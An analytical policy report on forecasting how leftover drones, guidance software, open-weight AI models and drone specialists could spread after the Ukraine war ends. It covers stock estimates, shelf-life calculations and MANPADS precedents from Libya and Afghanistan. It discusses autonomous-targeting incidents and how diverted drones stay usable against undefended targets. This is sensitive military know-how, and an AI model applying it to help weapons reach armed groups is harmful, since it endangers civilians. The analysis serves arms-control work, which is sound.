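# The spread of cheap autonomous weapons and open-weight AI after a war ends: how to forecast it and limit it

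## What a drone war leaves behind

After a war, arms and the means to make and use them can spread from the armies that fought it to criminals, armed groups and other states. Governments have faced this problem before with rifles, ammunition and shoulder-fired missiles. The war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has produced a different kind of arsenal, made up of cheap drones that are built in the millions and sometimes steered by software for part of the flight. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. When the fighting stops, there will still be unused drones in crates and guidance software on laptops, and many pilots and engineers will need other work. Officials who want to limit the damage have to estimate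 early how much of this equipment and expertise will spread, because guarding drones is easier than recovering them.

### The machines

The FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small quadcopter descended from hobby racing drones. Its pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's camera, and usually attacks by flying the drone and its explosive straight into the target. A basic one costs a few hundred dollars. Soldiers can turn the same airframe into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing what it carries, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes. A single FPV strike takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack.

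One-way attack drones are larger aircraft that fly to a distant target and explode there. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. CSIS reports that Russia sent about 5,300 drones of this type against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. The Russian Molniya is a simpler machine made of foam and plywood, with a range of tens of kilometres. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, civilian engineers and volunteers first assembled it in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. This matters for forecasting because a drone that volunteers can build can spread without anyone stealing the design.

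Sea drones are uncrewed boats. One of them, Ukraine's Magura V7, reportedly carries anti-aircraft missiles. Ground drones mostly haul supplies and bring out the wounded. Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 203,000 such missions in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Livingstone (2026) reported in February, in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, that machines increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line. Boats and ground vehicles are much bulkier than an FPV drone, though, and harder to carry off unnoticed.

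### From remote control to autonomy

People use the word "autonomous" for very different machines. In this report, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons uses nearly the same definition. Software can also do smaller parts of this job in weapons that don't meet the definition.

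| Step | What a person does | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Flies the drone and picks the target, over a radio link or a thin fibre-optic cable | Keeps the aircraft stable |
| Assisted flight | Flies or supervises, and picks the target | Helps the drone find its way when satellite signals fail, and marks likely targets on the screen |
| Terminal guidance | Picks the target | Steers the last stretch, even if the link breaks |
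| Full autonomy | Sends the drone to an area or an objective | Finds, chooses and attacks the target |

The first three steps were all in common use in 2026. Most drones still relied on remote control, which requires a continuous link to an operator. If jamming or terrain cut that link, they crashed or drifted off course. *Defining Autonomy* reports that target recognition and navigation aids had become routine in Ukraine.

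Terminal guidance spread later. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March 2025 that the software flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres to a target a person had chosen, and that people still flew most drones on both sides all the way to the target. Attacks with terminal guidance took one or two drones per target, while hand-flown attacks might need eight or nine. By 2026, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the same function was on Ukrainian interceptors and on the mid-range drones hitting Russian supply lines at depths beyond 100 kilometres.

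Autonomous targeting was unreliable at first. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Both armies had enough trouble of this kind in 2024 and early 2025 that they put their effort into fibre-optic drones, which still need a pilot but avoid jamming.

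Full autonomy is much rarer. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) points to two incidents. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the first, a Ukrainian test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, that became public only in June 2026. Ten quadcopters flew toward the front line with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who has spoken about the test, wants those rules changed and is building a 64-drone interceptor battery, so he has a stake in how the test is reported. In August, Small Wars Journal still qualified its account with "if confirmed".

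In the second incident, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone flew to a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, missed the propane tanks its software had been trained to recognise, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. According to New York Times reporting relayed in *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), Ukrainian forensic teams found no antenna or other link to an operator in the wreckage, only a small Nvidia computer of a kind that hobbyists buy for a few hundred dollars. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence of how much the software chose, since people had already picked the filling station.

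CSIS's April 2026 report on Russia judges that the country has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", a drone called the V2U. Captured examples have no parts for operator control but carry enough computing power to recognise targets, and Ukrainian observers have seen V2Us pick targets independently and fly in coordinated groups. *Defining Autonomy*, another CSIS publication that shares an author with the report, holds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest. The two judgements are compatible because the second uses a stricter definition, under which a machine must receive a goal, then plan its own route, find the target and work out how to strike it. A V2U could fall short of this and still be an autonomous weapon by the ordinary definition.

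Looser uses of the word "autonomous" cause more trouble. An opinion piece, The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), describes Ukraine's Hornet drones as striking "without human intervention". The Strategist lists the Hornet among drones with terminal lock guidance, which is a step lower on the scale. Manufacturers also exaggerate autonomy. The Russian firm ZALA Aero has been credited with Lancet strikes on fast Ukrainian sea drones, supposedly with much improved guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's. When a report calls a stolen or smuggled drone "autonomous", an analyst should therefore check which row of the table it belongs in before counting it.

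It is uncertain how long the present mix of drones will last. One developer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, says that both sides are already capable of full autonomy but do not use it widely. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). If the war ended this winter, the drones left over would probably be mostly hand-flown or terminally guided, with a small number of fully autonomous ones. Each further year of fighting would likely increase the fully autonomous share.

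### Words for what goes missing

Diversion happens when a weapon, part or file passes from an authorised holder to an unauthorised one, by theft, loss, sale, capture or transfer. A storekeeper who sells a crate of FPV drones out of an army depot has diverted them. Leakage is the total diverted from a war's leftover weapons, parts, software and skills. If a gang gets that crate, a copied guidance program and paid lessons from a pilot, all three count as leakage.

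"Unaccounted for" differs from both words because it describes anything missing from the records. An FPV drone that a unit fired without filling in the form is unaccounted for, even though it was destroyed. Trophy weapons, which soldiers capture or find on the battlefield, cause the opposite error because they still exist, but soldiers often leave them out of inventories.

Stockpile management is how lawful holders of weapons and ammunition count, guard, maintain and dispose of them. For example, a depot might check its warheads against a list every month and destroy those too old to be safe. Disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR) programmes collect weapons from fighters and help the fighters return to civilian life. Typically, a fighter hands in a rifle at a camp, leaves the armed group and gets help to train for a job such as electrician. Drone pilots pose a problem for these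 programmes because they still have their skills after handing in all their equipment.

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody can recall the model afterwards. CSIS's report on Russia finds that Russian developers build government and military applications on Meta's Llama and other open-weight models, including Mistral from France and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. Downloading a public model is not diversion, since the developer authorised everybody to use it. But an army may adapt such a model with its own secret battlefield data, and it would be diversion if that version leaked.

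### Four things that can spread

Each complete weapon has to be built separately, deteriorates in storage and loses value as defences improve. It may also carry markings that let an investigator trace it to a factory or a unit.

Parts are harder to track because most were never military goods. Buyers can get replacements from ordinary shops, many parts will keep for years, and a serial number may identify the manufacturer but not the resellers who handled the part afterward. CSIS examined 705 components relevant to AI, such as processors, memory and sensors, from Russian drones. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, mostly as commercial electronics, despite sanctions and export controls. If a state under heavy sanctions can obtain such parts, controls on those left in Ukrainian or Russian warehouses will close only one of several supply routes.

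Unlike both, software and data can be copied at almost no cost, and the original stays in place, so an inventory will not reveal the loss. The files never wear out, but they can become less useful. The Russian firm Kronshtadt developed a system for continually retraining target-recognition models, because models trained on earlier battlefield data may do worse as conditions change. Ukrainian companies make guidance and recognition software as standalone modules that fit many kinds of drone, so the software can spread without the aircraft.

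Drone specialists can teach others, although they cannot be copied like software. Their skills go stale without practice or news from the front. They have no serial numbers to trace across borders, but their employment records, travel and messages may leave a trail. Russia expects to need nearly a million drone specialists by 2030, many of them for civilian work, and its private drone schools have been training crews to use new technology faster than the state system has.

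The four are worth estimating separately because they can substitute for one another. A gang with a crate of hand-flown FPV drones needs a skilled pilot. Terminal guidance software reduces the skill required, so a software leak may make weapons that leaked earlier more dangerous, and a forecast that only counts drones would not account for this danger.

### Where the war stands

The war in Ukraine was still going on in early December 2026. Delegations from Russia, Ukraine and the United States had met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, but the only tangible result was a large prisoner exchange, with no breakthrough on a ceasefire or territory, according to Euronews' *Abu Dhabi peace talks end with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026). Davyd Arakhamia, a Ukrainian negotiator, spoke of "good momentum" toward a resolution before the New Year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says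 peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026).

Three weeks later there was less reason for that hope. European, Ukrainian and American officials met online on 4 December to prepare for further talks, but the parties had not set a date, and Russia had attacked Kyiv daily over the previous week (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). That day, Britain and France accused Moscow of stalling.

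The war in Ukraine has not ended. Investigators can study diversion during the fighting, but statements about what will happen to the stocks, the software and the veterans afterwards are mostly forecasts. The date of a ceasefire is also unknown, and it will affect how many drones remain and how autonomous they are.

### The order of the work

A forecast of this kind needs several estimates, and some of them depend on others.

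1. Count the weapons likely to remain, and estimate their service half-life, the time after which half of them no longer work or no longer have their effect. This sets the size of the pool from which complete weapons can leak, and how long the danger lasts.
2. Find a base rate: how often weapons leaked, and how often anyone used them, in comparable past cases. The best records concern MANPADS (man-portable air defence systems, the shoulder-fired missiles that can bring down aircraft), looted depots and post-war small arms. They give the forecast a starting point other than alarm.
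3. Check the reports of weapons already leaking from Ukraine, and move the starting point up or down accordingly.
4. Estimate the spread of software, battlefield data and open-weight models separately, because a count of stolen objects cannot capture something that leaves the original behind.
5. Estimate what demobilized operators and engineers will do, since they decide whether leaked equipment gets used well.
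6. Subtract what the same groups could have done with goods they can buy anyway. The remainder is the added harm, and it is the figure that should drive spending.
7. Compare the available measures, from guarding, destroying and buying back stocks to tracing parts, locking software and applying existing treaties, by how much of that harm each would prevent and at what cost.
8. Combine the estimates into probabilities with dates attached, so that later events can prove them wrong.

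## Counting the weapons left over and how long they will work

Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and could build 10 million in 2026. These production figures are a poor measure of how many drones will be left after the war, because crews fly most drones within weeks of getting them, and those destroyed in attacks cannot spread later. A forecaster needs to know how many drones are in storage when the fighting stops, how many the factories deliver afterwards, and roughly how long those drones will stay useful.

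### From yearly output to stock

Ukraine's drone output has roughly doubled each year. *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives 800,000 drones for 2023, 2.2 million for 2024 and at least 4 million for 2025. In *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, Nieczypor and Matuszak had expected more than 4.5 million for 2025. The figures for 2026 vary more. In January a deputy defence minister spoke of 7 million. By June President Zelenskyy was forecasting 10 million by the end of the year (Костенко, 2026, *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). In July he described 10 million as the current yearly rate and 20 million as the target (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The newest figure, from late November, is 8 to 9 million FPV drones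 alone (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*).

Some of these numbers describe what factories could make, others what they made, and others what the army ordered or received, and the differences are large. The online forum Just Security puts Ukraine's capacity in early 2026 at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, but Ukraine made about 3 million in 2025. In October the defence ministry announced that deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times their earlier level, an increase of almost 270 percent. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, gets the percentage wrong and refers to production instead of deliveries.

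Deliveries are the right starting point, but the ministry gave no unit totals, so outsiders have to estimate them. According to Укрінформ's *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА* (2026), FPV contracts by October were 54 percent above those for all of 2025. According to ArmyInform's *the Armed Forces of Ukraine will receive 3 million FPV drones* (2025), the ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. If it contracted for about that many in 2025, the 2026 contracts total about 3.7 million, or 400,000 a month. The November figure implies 670,000 to 750,000 a month. Purchases outside the agency, orders carried over from 2025 and exaggeration could each explain part of the difference. A fair range for FPV deliveries is therefore 400,000 to 750,000 a month.

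The stock follows from a simple rule, known in queueing theory as Little's law:

stock = drones delivered per month × average months from delivery to use

As long as deliveries and use are roughly in balance, an army that receives 600,000 drones a month and flies each one about a month later will have about 600,000 on hand at any moment, whether it has been fighting for one year or ten.

Subtracting all the drones used from all the drones delivered is a poor way to estimate how many are left, because the result is a small difference between two huge numbers. Ukrainian forces will have received roughly 8 to 12 million FPV drones over 2025 and 2026. If the records of use were wrong by 5 percent, the estimate would shift by 400,000 to 600,000 drones, which may be as much as the stock itself.

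There is little evidence on how long drones are held before use. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) reports that drones already in stock reach units an average of nine days after an order through DOT-Chain Defence, a state marketplace where units choose their own equipment. That figure leaves out the time a drone waits before the order and after it arrives. Ukrainian military intelligence put Russia's reserve of Geran drones, its versions of the Shahed, at around 6,200 in August, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile* (2026). Russia launched nearly 5,000 long-range drones in July, so it held about five weeks' supply at that rate. Russia saves up Gerans for mass attacks, so FPV drones probably wait less. Two weeks to two months seems a reasonable range for FPV drones.

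| Average time in store | 400,000 delivered a month | 750,000 delivered a month |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 200,000 | 375,000 |
| One month | 400,000 | 750,000 |
| Two months | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

The table's middle estimate is about 600,000 Ukrainian FPV drones, but it depends a good deal on the date. In early 2025, Ukrainian forces were receiving about 200,000 drones of all types a month, according to Militarnyi's *In 2025, the Ukrainian Defense Forces started receiving about 200 thousand drones* (2025), so the same assumption of one month's supply in storage would have given a stock of only 200,000.

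The estimate could be too low. Чиренко (2026) reported in *Українські дронарі уразили 226 тисяч цілей окупантів за місяць* that Ukrainian drone units flew 449,000 missions in July 2026, and some of those drones came back. If deliveries are near 750,000 a month, then hundreds of thousands of drones a month are not being lost on missions. Some will be faulty, some will crash in training, and units will strip others for parts. The rest could be going into storage. There was little sign of this in 2025, when, by Nieczypor and Matuszak's account, a typical brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. It is unclear whether this has changed in 2026. If just 100,000 a month had gone into storage since the spring, the stock would now be closer to 1.5 million.

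Forecasters have to infer Russian FPV stocks from use. Russia flew 8,836 one-way attack drones on one day in early December and more than 10,000 on one day in October, according to *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026). At 9,000 a day, a month's supply would be about 270,000. This may be too high, because the busiest days are the most likely to make the news.

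Some also claim that Russia keeps hardly any reserve. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russian FPV use fell 18 percent in February 2026, probably because of strikes on drone stores. Militarnyi's *Syrskyi* (2026) lists at least 15 strikes on drone facilities over two months. But February is three days shorter than January, which would explain about half of the fall if he compared monthly totals. Manufacture dates on wreckage are better evidence. *Days-Old Shahed Drone Strike on Kharkiv* (Kohanets, 2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, used these dates to find that Shaheds typically arrive 5 to 15 days after leaving the factory. Multiplying those ages by July's launch rate (Little's law) gives a stock of 800 to 2,400 drones, well below 6,200.

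The two estimates can both be right. Beskrestnov wrote in June, after Russia launched a record 8,150 long-range drones in May. Launches had dropped by July, while the projections that Kohanets cites imply output of around 9,000 long-range drones a month by midsummer, including decoys. Several thousand could have gone into storage in July alone. Wreckage also shows only the age of the drones that Russia launches. If crews launch the newest first, older ones can stay in storage indefinitely.

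The figures so far are for the day of the ceasefire, but deliveries would continue after it. Ukraine's procurement agency signed about $8 billion of drone contracts in the first half of 2026, and in October €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Kyiv by the end of the year was still unspent, according to Powers. At 600,000 a month, three more months of deliveries would add 1.8 million FPV drones, three times the number in store at the ceasefire. Stocks of long-range drones would grow too. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine was making about 300 a day in August and wanted to reach 1,000. The final stock may depend more on what officials do about open contracts in the first few weeks than on what is already in the depots.

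### Who holds the drones

Records get worse as a drone passes from its maker to an army depot or straight to a unit. The procurement agency should know what it bought and which unit received it. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2025), the army received 3 million FPV drones in 2025. The agency supplied 2.4 million of them and DOT-Chain another 200,000. The remaining 400,000 or so, more than one in eight, came by other routes, presumably including donations and units' own purchases.

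Volunteers are a large part of the reason. Nieczypor and Matuszak describe how the state underfunded drone units early in the war and public fundraising filled the gap. Many volunteers assembled drones in home workshops, to varying standards. In 2025 the Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of the Ukrainian army devoted to drones, were operating more than 250 models. A store list entry of "FPV drones, 200" could cover machines with different radios, batteries and payloads, and an inspector could not tell from it whether someone had replaced good drones with bad ones.

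Records of use are probably the weakest. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on new equipment, so crews have much more reason to document hits than losses. Nieczypor and Matuszak cite one estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of all drones on both sides in 2024. In the records, a drone that was sold looks the same as one that lost its signal and disappeared over the front.

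Manufacturers will be a bigger problem after the war than during it. The number of new aerospace companies in Ukraine, nearly all of them in drones, rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, with another 107 in the first four months of 2025. Many depend on a single customer. When orders stop, some are likely to go bankrupt with unsold drones, rejected batches and components in stock, and their creditors will want to sell whatever they can.

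Nobody has a good count of captured and abandoned weapons. *Tomorrow's Fire* (2025), a report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), cites official data that put the number of trophy weapons in Ukraine at 1 to 5 million. When the country opened a register for them in December 2024, people registered 2,000 in the first month. Most trophy weapons are firearms, but the category also includes drones. A jammed drone often comes down mostly intact, sometimes with its explosive still attached, and lies in a field until somebody finds it.

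### Three ways the war could end

How the war ends will affect how many drones remain, what happens to the factories and who can buy from them. In January 2025 GI-TOC brought more than 60 officials and specialists to Brussels to play through a peace agreement, a stalemate and a decisive victory, taking the roles of criminals, police and policymakers. The exercise did not estimate how likely each ending was. It dealt mainly with guns and took place before most of the growth in drone output, so its results need some extending to cover drones.

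Under the peace agreement, martial law ends and civilians get 90 days to hand in trophy weapons. Soldiers start to go home, border checks ease and Black Sea shipping resumes. Drone stocks would keep rising for some months as existing contracts were filled, and then orders would collapse. Manufacturers would be looking for foreign customers just as the ports reopened. The players expected some veterans to set up legal businesses and export heavier weapons to the Middle East and Africa. They also expected high demand for veterans' skill at weaponising drones.

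A stalemate would probably leave the most drones, because both armies would keep fighting at a lower intensity and use the time to refill their arsenals. If Ukraine went on receiving 600,000 FPV drones a month but flew only half of them, it would add 3.6 million to its stockpile in a year, before allowing for ageing. The players worried that corrupt military personnel would sell weapons from the refilled arsenals, especially domestically made ones, which Western donors do not monitor. Domestic firms made 96 percent of the drones that Ukraine's forces received in 2024. Production lines would stay busy, and legal exports would probably stay modest while the army had first claim on output.

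The players decided during the exercise that a Russian victory deserved more attention than they had planned. "The defeat of Ukraine would be catastrophic for arms flows," one of them said. Ukrainian stockpile management could collapse, with hundreds of thousands of soldiers dispersing with their weapons and criminals taking abandoned supplies. The drone factories would close, be captured by Russia or move abroad with their designs. If Ukraine won, much the same would happen to its own stocks as under a peace agreement, but it would also have to deal with whatever Russian units left behind in the territory it regained, without Russia's records of it.

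A larger stock of drones does not necessarily mean more leakage. A stalemate builds the largest stock, but most of it stays under guard. A Russian victory might leave fewer drones but a much larger share of them unaccounted for.

### How long a stored drone stays useful

A rifle kept dry and oiled works for decades. Weapons from the Balkan wars of the 1990s still supply organised crime in Europe, GI-TOC notes, and criminals there sometimes waited years for police attention to fade before selling them. An FPV drone loses its value much faster.

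The battery is the part that most limits a drone's physical shelf life. Lithium batteries lose capacity even when unused, and lose it faster in hot places such as an unventilated shed in summer. Armies have not published failure rates for stored FPV drones. Half of a batch might be unreliable after two to five years, an estimate based on how ordinary lithium packs age, with an allowance for rough assembly and poor storage. The working assumption here is three years.

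Drones and their recognition software also go out of date, even when the drones still work. In 2024, radio-controlled drones faced thousands of Russian jammers covering many frequencies. Russia introduced drones controlled through fibre-optic cable that summer and was using them in large numbers by early 2025. Ukraine tested its own in March and delivered the first in April. Long-range drones have changed almost as quickly. Russia launched 180 jet-powered Gerans in all of 2025 and 1,400 between the start of June and mid-August 2026, by which time it was building more of them than ordinary Geran-2s, according to Daily News' *Виробництво реактивних "шахедів" у рф перевищило випуск звичайних "Герань-2"* (2026).

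None of the older types became useless all at once, and most FPV drones still fly by radio. But half of a stock seems to lose its effect in about a year against an army that keeps its defenses up to date. It could easily be six months or eighteen.

If the two causes act independently, their rates add. With a half-life of three years from ageing and one year from countermeasures, the combined half-life *T* is given by 1/*T* = 1/3 + 1/1, so *T* is nine months. A prison, a rival gang's house or a rural police station usually has no jammers or interceptor crews, so against these targets only ageing counts and *T* is three years. The share still useful after *t* years is 2 to the power of −*t*/*T*. The table applies this to a stock of 600,000, with rifles at an assumed half-life of 30 years for comparison.

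| Still useful after | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones against a modern army | 240,000 | 38,000 | 6,000 | under 100 |
| FPV drones against undefended targets | 480,000 | 300,000 | 190,000 | 60,000 |
| Rifles | 590,000 | 560,000 | 530,000 | 480,000 |

The smooth decline is a simplification. Batteries from one production run tend to fail at around the same time, so the number of working weapons in a real stock might stay fairly steady for two or three years and then drop sharply. The ten-year column in particular is only a rough guide.

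Even so, the difference between the first two rows matters because an officer who judges old drones by what they can do at the front will dismiss them as useless after a year or two, when most could still kill someone in a city. Drones also store much less well than rifles. A trafficker who keeps both for five years will lose most of the drones but very few of the rifles. If complete drones leak in quantity, most should appear within about three years of the ceasefire.

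### Whether the parts outlive the drone

A drone's frame, motors, camera and electronics may last for ten years or more, even if its battery dies sooner, and someone with the right skills can replace whatever has failed. If we assume that drones in skilled hands have a half-life of ten years, 420,000 of the 600,000 would still be usable against undefended targets after five years, instead of 190,000.

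Rebuilding old FPV drones adds little to the danger, because anyone able to do it could also build a new one from parts on open sale. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, along with motors, batteries, cameras and radios. A new FPV drone costs $300 to $400, so a salvaged frame and motors save a criminal group a few hundred dollars per drone at most.

The objection holds for parts that shops do not sell, especially warheads. Farmers in France and Belgium still plough up live shells from the First World War, and the explosives in a drone's warhead will probably outlast its battery. Military guidance modules can also remain useful, since the hardware keeps and new software can bring it up to date. An analyst should list warheads and guidance modules separately from complete drones, because the short half-life of the drones would otherwise make the whole stock look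 safer than it is.

### Keeping, exporting or scrapping

Ukraine will probably want to keep a large drone force. In CSIS's *Fewer Soldiers, More Drones*, Benjamin Jensen argues that the country cannot rule out another Russian attack even with security guarantees, and that it has too few people to rely on infantry. He wants a post-war army with fewer soldiers than in 2025 but more drones, a reserve that includes programmers and engineers, and continued support for the small and medium firms that built up wartime production.

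The half-life makes this harder than it sounds. Suppose Ukraine kept a reserve of a million FPV drones fit to fight Russia. With a half-life of nine months, it would have to replace or upgrade about 900,000 a year. That is about a tenth of the 8 to 9 million in the November estimate, so the reserve could not sustain the whole industry. Replacing the drones would also leave hundreds of thousands a year that are too old for the front but still dangerous elsewhere. A large standing force therefore creates a permanent disposal problem, which Jensen does not discuss. Upgrading radios and software instead of buying new drones would reduce that problem.

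Exporting is the natural next step for the factories, and Nieczypor and Matuszak see strong potential for it once the fighting ends. Some of the connections already exist. A drone alliance between the EU and Ukraine started work in September 2026, and British companies are getting access to Ukrainian battlefield data. But rich buyers will want current models, so the most likely customers for surplus from the war are poorer states and private security firms, whose records may be no better than a front-line battalion's.

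Destroying half a million FPV drones, at $300 to $400 each, would write off $150 to $200 million, around 2 percent of what Ukraine committed to drones in the first half of 2026. Timing is a bigger obstacle than cost. The stock will be largest and most useful to thieves in the first year after a ceasefire, but that is also when Ukraine will be most afraid that the war will restart, and no defence minister is likely to destroy working drones then. The drones that can be scrapped early are the obsolete, faulty and unidentifiable ones, which also have the worst records.

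## Learning from shoulder-fired missiles

Until the war is over, nobody can measure what share of Ukraine's drones will escape government control, so a forecaster has to start from earlier wars. The closest precedent is MANPADS, the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. One person can carry and fire one, it fits in the back of a car, and most models guide themselves to the target. Old ones are fairly cheap. *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation* (Federation of American Scientists, 2004) put the black-market price of early models at several thousand dollars and of later ones at more than $30,000. Governments have worried about these missiles since the 1970s, so the records are unusually good for an illicit weapon.

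A typical system has three parts: a missile sealed in a disposable launch tube, a reusable launcher called a gripstock, and a single-use battery. Nobody can fire it without all three. Officials and journalists often count the parts separately and call the total "missiles", which explains some of the confusion about Libya.

### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi's government bought MANPADS in bulk in the 1970s and 1980s. When the uprising against him began in early 2011, rebels overran and looted depots in eastern Libya. That April, General Carter Ham, head of US Africa Command, told Congress that Libya might have had as many as 20,000 of the missiles before the fighting. *Missing Missiles* (2015), by the Geneva research centre Small Arms Survey, traces what happened to them.

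US officials later explained that Ham had meant major components, such as missiles or gripstocks, so the number of complete weapons was lower. Contractors for the State Department gathered data from about 80 storage sites and found evidence that 17,546 missiles had been delivered. A UN mission put the total at 18,156. Before the war, research institutes had estimated that Libya had between 350 and 1,500.

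By early February 2012, American, British and Libyan teams had secured about 5,000 missiles and components, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Hunt for MANPADS in Libya*. The 20,000 total covers everything Libya imported over four decades, so subtracting 5,000 from it overstates how many missiles were missing. Libyan forces had used some in training and combat, Gaddafi had passed others to foreign governments and armed groups, and NATO aircraft then bombed dozens of depots. Libyan air defence staff told the UN mission that the regime had given away about 12,000 missiles. If they were right, only about 6,000 were in the country in 2011, and perhaps 1,000 were still missing by the following February. It is unclear whether the UN mission could check the claim.

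Published estimates are higher than that. *MANPADS on the Loose* (Roach and Zuckerman, 2012) reported that about 10,000 missiles were still unaccounted for in November 2012. A British official gave Small Arms Survey a range of 3,000 to 12,000 for 2013. That wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure would.

Far fewer missiles turned up outside Libya. By early 2015, officials or journalists had reported them in at least nine countries and territories. UN experts examined 32 missiles or launch tubes seized in Lebanon, Mali, Tunisia and the Central African Republic, comparing their lot and serial numbers with Libyan ones. This total is generous, since the French government traced only "at least two" of the 13 tubes from Mali to Libya, and the single tube from the Central African Republic may have left Libya before the war. Algeria and Chad reported larger seizures, including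 100 "antiaircraft missiles" in one Algerian cache, but outsiders could not examine them. Adding those claims brings the total to roughly 200.

| Libyan missiles | Number | Share of 18,000 imported |
|---|---|---|
| Unaccounted for in 2013, high estimate | 12,000 | 67% |
| Unaccounted for in 2013, low estimate | 3,000 | 17% |
| Reported abroad, including unchecked claims | about 200 | 1% |
| Examined abroad by UN experts | 32 | 0.2% |

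For every missile that UN experts examined abroad, between 90 and 375 were unaccounted for. Border guards miss most of what smugglers carry, so the table doesn't prove that smuggling was rare. If guards caught one missile in ten, and if the unchecked claims are true, about 2,000 missiles left Libya, or two-thirds of the low estimate of those missing. If we count only the 32 missiles that UN experts examined, the same detection rate implies that 320 left.

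The evidence on use is stronger, because a missile attack on an airliner is hard to hide. Small Arms Survey found that the looted missiles had "little discernible effect" on illicit use in the region. North Africa had no documented MANPADS attacks on commercial airliners in the four years after the looting. The only documented successful attack on any aircraft there was in January 2014, when militants in Egypt's Sinai shot down a military helicopter and killed five soldiers. That missile was probably from the Igla series, a newer Russian type that Libya is not known to have owned in shoulder-fired form.

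Even with no attacks, we can estimate a rough upper limit on the attack rate. If attacks happened independently and at a steady rate, there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none when three were expected. Between 3,000 and 12,000 missiles were missing for four years, which makes 12,000 to 48,000 missile-years. The rate of attacks on airliners was therefore probably below one a year for every 4,000 missing missiles, or for every 16,000 if the high estimate is right. The true limit is higher because attacks are not independent, since a group that succeeds once tends to attack again within weeks.

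### The Afghan Stingers

The United States gave Afghan fighters the Stinger, a much better missile than Libya's, in 1986 and 1987 for use against Soviet aircraft. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) reports that about 1,000 were supplied and some 500 were left when Soviet troops withdrew in 1989. Rare Historical Photos, a popular history site and a weak source, reports that around 600 were unaccounted for in 1996. More missiles can't be missing than were left, so at least one of these counts is wrong, and the number supplied may have been well above 1,000. If 1,000 to 2,000 were supplied and the count of 600 is right, 30 to 60 percent were missing, which is within the range for Libya.

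In the early 1990s, the CIA tried to buy the missiles back. The Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s* reports that the agency offered as much as $100,000 each, and that some came back but many did not, partly because fighters considered the Stinger effective. Only Rare Historical Photos gives totals: $55 million to buy back around 300 missiles, or about $183,000 each. That average is far above the reported maximum, which suggests that the $55 million was a budget or covered more than purchases. If 300 were bought and 600 are still missing, the programme recovered about one in three of the missiles outside American control. The site also says the United States got most of its Stingers back, which seems inconsistent with those figures.

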